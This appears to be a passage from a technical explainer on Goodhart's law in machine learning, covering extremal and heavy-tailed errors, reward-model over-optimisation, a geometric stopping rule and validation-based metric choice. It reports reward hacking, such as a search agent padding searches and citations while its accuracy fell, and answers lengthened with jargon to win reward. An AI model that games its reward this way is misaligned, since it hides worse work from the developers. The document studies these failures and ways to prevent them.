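In the extremal type, selection reaches options for which the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. A language model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has to the full extent and the others lack. The rewards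 are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Reward and acceptability still have a correlation of 0.82 when answers are weighted by how often the model gives them, because the third answer is rare.

If a developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the averages are:

| Answers drawn | Reward of the chosen answer | Acceptability of the chosen answer |
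|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild selection helps because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Stronger selection finds the third.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional errors are easier to handle because someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it, as in the formula above. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. In the example, a developer who tried only one, two and four answers would have seen steady improvement.

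An exact metric on a finite sample shows the regressional type whenever the learner selects among models with noisy scores. The highest-scoring of the 1,000 guessing classifiers, at 66%, is a pure example. An exact metric can also show something like the extremal type. Training risk may be a good guide to true risk among simple models but a poor one among models flexible enough to memorise the sample, and a learner that keeps lowering its training risk may end up with one of these flexible models. When the metric is exact, enough data from the workload fixes both problems.

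### Why the tail of the error matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked when over-optimising a measure is merely useless and when it makes the goal worse. In their basic model, the measure is again M = G + ξ, where the discrepancy ξ is independent of the goal G. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become rarer.

Suppose the goal G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone accepts only options that score above a threshold on the measure. The table compares three distributions of the discrepancy, each with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 or slightly less. For the power law, the chance of a discrepancy above x is (0.06/x)^2.5. The measure's correlation with the goal is about 0.95 in all three cases.

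| Lowest score accepted | Average goal, normal discrepancy | Average goal, exponential discrepancy | Average goal, power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

To score above 5, the best possible option needs a discrepancy of more than 4, and a worthless option needs one of more than 5. Under the exponential distribution, a discrepancy above 4 is about 22,000 times as likely as one above 5. The corresponding ratio is the same for every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold further neither helps nor hurts. Under the power law, the ratio at a threshold of 5 is only 1.75, so a very high score is almost no evidence about the goal, and stricter selection undoes the earlier improvement.

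For heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, accepting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The actual turning point can be far from this limit. In the power-law column, it comes when about 7% of options remain, while the formula gives about 30%. In one of their examples, where the goal was also heavy-tailed, harm appeared only when selecting about one option in four million.

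Although they regard overfitting as a case of the same law, they say it isn't yet clear how to use their analysis to predict it, because nobody knows what distribution of models training produces. Independent sampling noise is also unlikely to fully explain harmful overfitting. For error rates, the noise has a light tail, and if candidates come from a single pool and are each scored on the same number of random cases, a higher score never implies a lower expected accuracy. Harmful overfitting requires a discrepancy that varies with the kind of model. In the regression example, fitting 50 useless features made the training error too low, whereas the training error of a model that always predicted zero was unbiased.

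Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, optimising the measure keeps raising the goal whatever the correlation between them. In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is low. Optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum, and faster if the tail is lighter. So when the goal and the discrepancy are related, the weight of the tail is not enough to predict whether optimisation will do harm.

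### Over-optimising a reward model

Reward models let researchers measure these effects directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They scored the language model's answers with the gold model.

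They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original language model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is than the original to give that answer. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

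Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, so part of the problem was a shortage of data. The researchers attribute most of the decline to extremal errors on unfamiliar answers, because simple regressional noise would slow or stop the rise in the gold score but not make it fall.

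Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far more comparisons can help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In theory, with M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The limit should therefore rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit wastes information, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed √log M, although for the smallest proxy a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well. Adding data reduces this problem slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

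These experiments leave out mistakes in the ratings because the gold model's labels define the goal. A reward model trained on human ratings has both gaps, and either can cause the same fault. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. More ratings would correct this mistake if the preferred answers in the training data contained more apologies by chance, but would reinforce it if raters are too easily pleased by apologies.

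Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted results from methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that over-optimisation can begin during the first pass through the data. By Aitchison's argument, reusing cases cannot cause such early over-optimisation, so the training loss itself must differ from the goal.

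Recent studies found similar declines with rewards that developers had written themselves:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading open-ended answers. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while the score under the training rubrics rose to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak.
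- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out questions. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that could earn points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format, whether or not its answer was correct. Its reward reached about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

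More training questions would not remove the incentive, because the search agent would be rewarded for the same behaviour on any number of questions. The developers blamed the structure of the reward after doubling the maximum length of the agent's output had not prevented another collapse.

However, the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but still ranks answers correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. The paper also describes conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The harm depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

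### Two rewards at an angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimising the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

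For example, let two non-negative numbers x and y describe a policy, with x + y/2 at most 1 and y at most 1.6. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the agent increases x and y equally until both are 0.67, where it reaches the first limit. From there it can raise the proxy only by increasing y and reducing x, which it does until x = 0.2 and y = 1.6. During this second stage, the proxy rises from 1.33 to 1.8, but the true reward falls from 0.67 to 0.2.

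This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the agent's next step is at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. The step is certain to help only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The agent should therefore stop when

(increase in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

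In the example, the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 along the face, so the rule stops the agent at the face, where the true reward is highest.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many small environments and pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. A short planning horizon made the fall less severe, so it can also limit the harm from a wrong reward. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. But because it stops early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer's estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

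### When a penalty for moving away fails

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that the penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward have a heavy tail.

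To see why, suppose a model changes its behaviour so that a small share 10/t of its answers have a reward above t. This raises its average reward by about 10 or more. The divergence is roughly

(10/t) × log((10/t) / p)

where p is the original model's probability of giving such an answer. The results for two kinds of tail are:

| Reward threshold t | Share of extreme answers | Divergence if p = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if p = e^(−t) (light tail) |
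|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the extra reward while barely diverging from the original model, by giving rarer and more extreme answers. If those rewards are due to error, its answers are on average no better than the original model's. The model can reach any average reward this way, however strong the penalty. With the light tail, the same increase always requires a divergence of about 10.

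If the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, the penalty works as intended. If quality also has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two open reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

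If reward models generally have light tails, a heavy tail doesn't explain the declines in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the declines more likely happened because the reward's error depends on the answer's quality. They give an example in which true quality is normally distributed, and the reward is exact for unusually good or bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. Although the error averages zero at every level of quality, the highest rewards go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors. In the limit of strong selection, choosing answers by reward therefore doesn't improve their quality.

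The theorem proves that bad policies with high reward exist, not that training will find them. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it could distort a goal that does have extreme values, such as trading profits.

### Choosing a training metric

These theories rely on things developers rarely know, such as the tail of the error or the angle between two rewards. But if they can compute the exact metric on some held-out cases, they can compare training metrics directly. Let fₖ be the model trained on metric k, and let Vₖ be its average loss under the exact metric on cases that played no part in training. Then

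E[Vₖ | fₖ] = R(fₖ)

The true risk already includes the effects of both the metric gap and the sampling gap. The comparison therefore weighs lower variance against added bias without a separate estimate of either. The procedure is:

1. Hold out validation cases from the real workload. For the email provider, that means recent mail from all kinds of customers.
2. Train one model on the exact metric, with well-tuned regularisation, and others on a few alternative metrics.
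3. Score every model on the validation cases with the exact metric, and choose the best. Use the same scores to decide when to stop training.
4. Repeat the comparison as the training data grow. In the delivery example, the best choice changed after 12 deliveries.
5. Measure the chosen model's performance on a separate test set, used only for this.

The validation set has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. If two spam filters disagree on 4% of messages and have similar error rates, the difference between their measured error rates has a standard error of about √(0.04/m) on m messages. With 100 messages this is 2 percentage points, and with 1,600 it is half a point, which makes a one-point lead fairly convincing.

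When the goal is to satisfy people, their judgement may be the nearest thing to an exact metric. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a high reward-model score is not enough and recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, among other tests. These judgements can expose a reward model's mistakes, but not mistakes that the raters consistently make themselves.

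Choosing among many training metrics can also overfit the validation set. If K models are equally good and each validation score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the best score will overstate its model's performance by at most about s√(2 ln K) on average. Aouad and colleagues use the same growth rate in their model of reward optimisation. For filters with a true error rate of 5% and 1,000 validation messages, s is 0.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of ten equally good filters would look about 1 point better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 2.2 points better. The overstatement would be smaller for similar filters.

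Overfitting to the validation set is a minor problem when a developer compares a few candidate metrics on thousands of validation cases. It becomes serious if an automatic search adjusts the training metric over thousands of trials, because the validation set is then effectively a training set with an exact metric. The developer can limit the search to a few settings, collect new validation cases for each round, or both.
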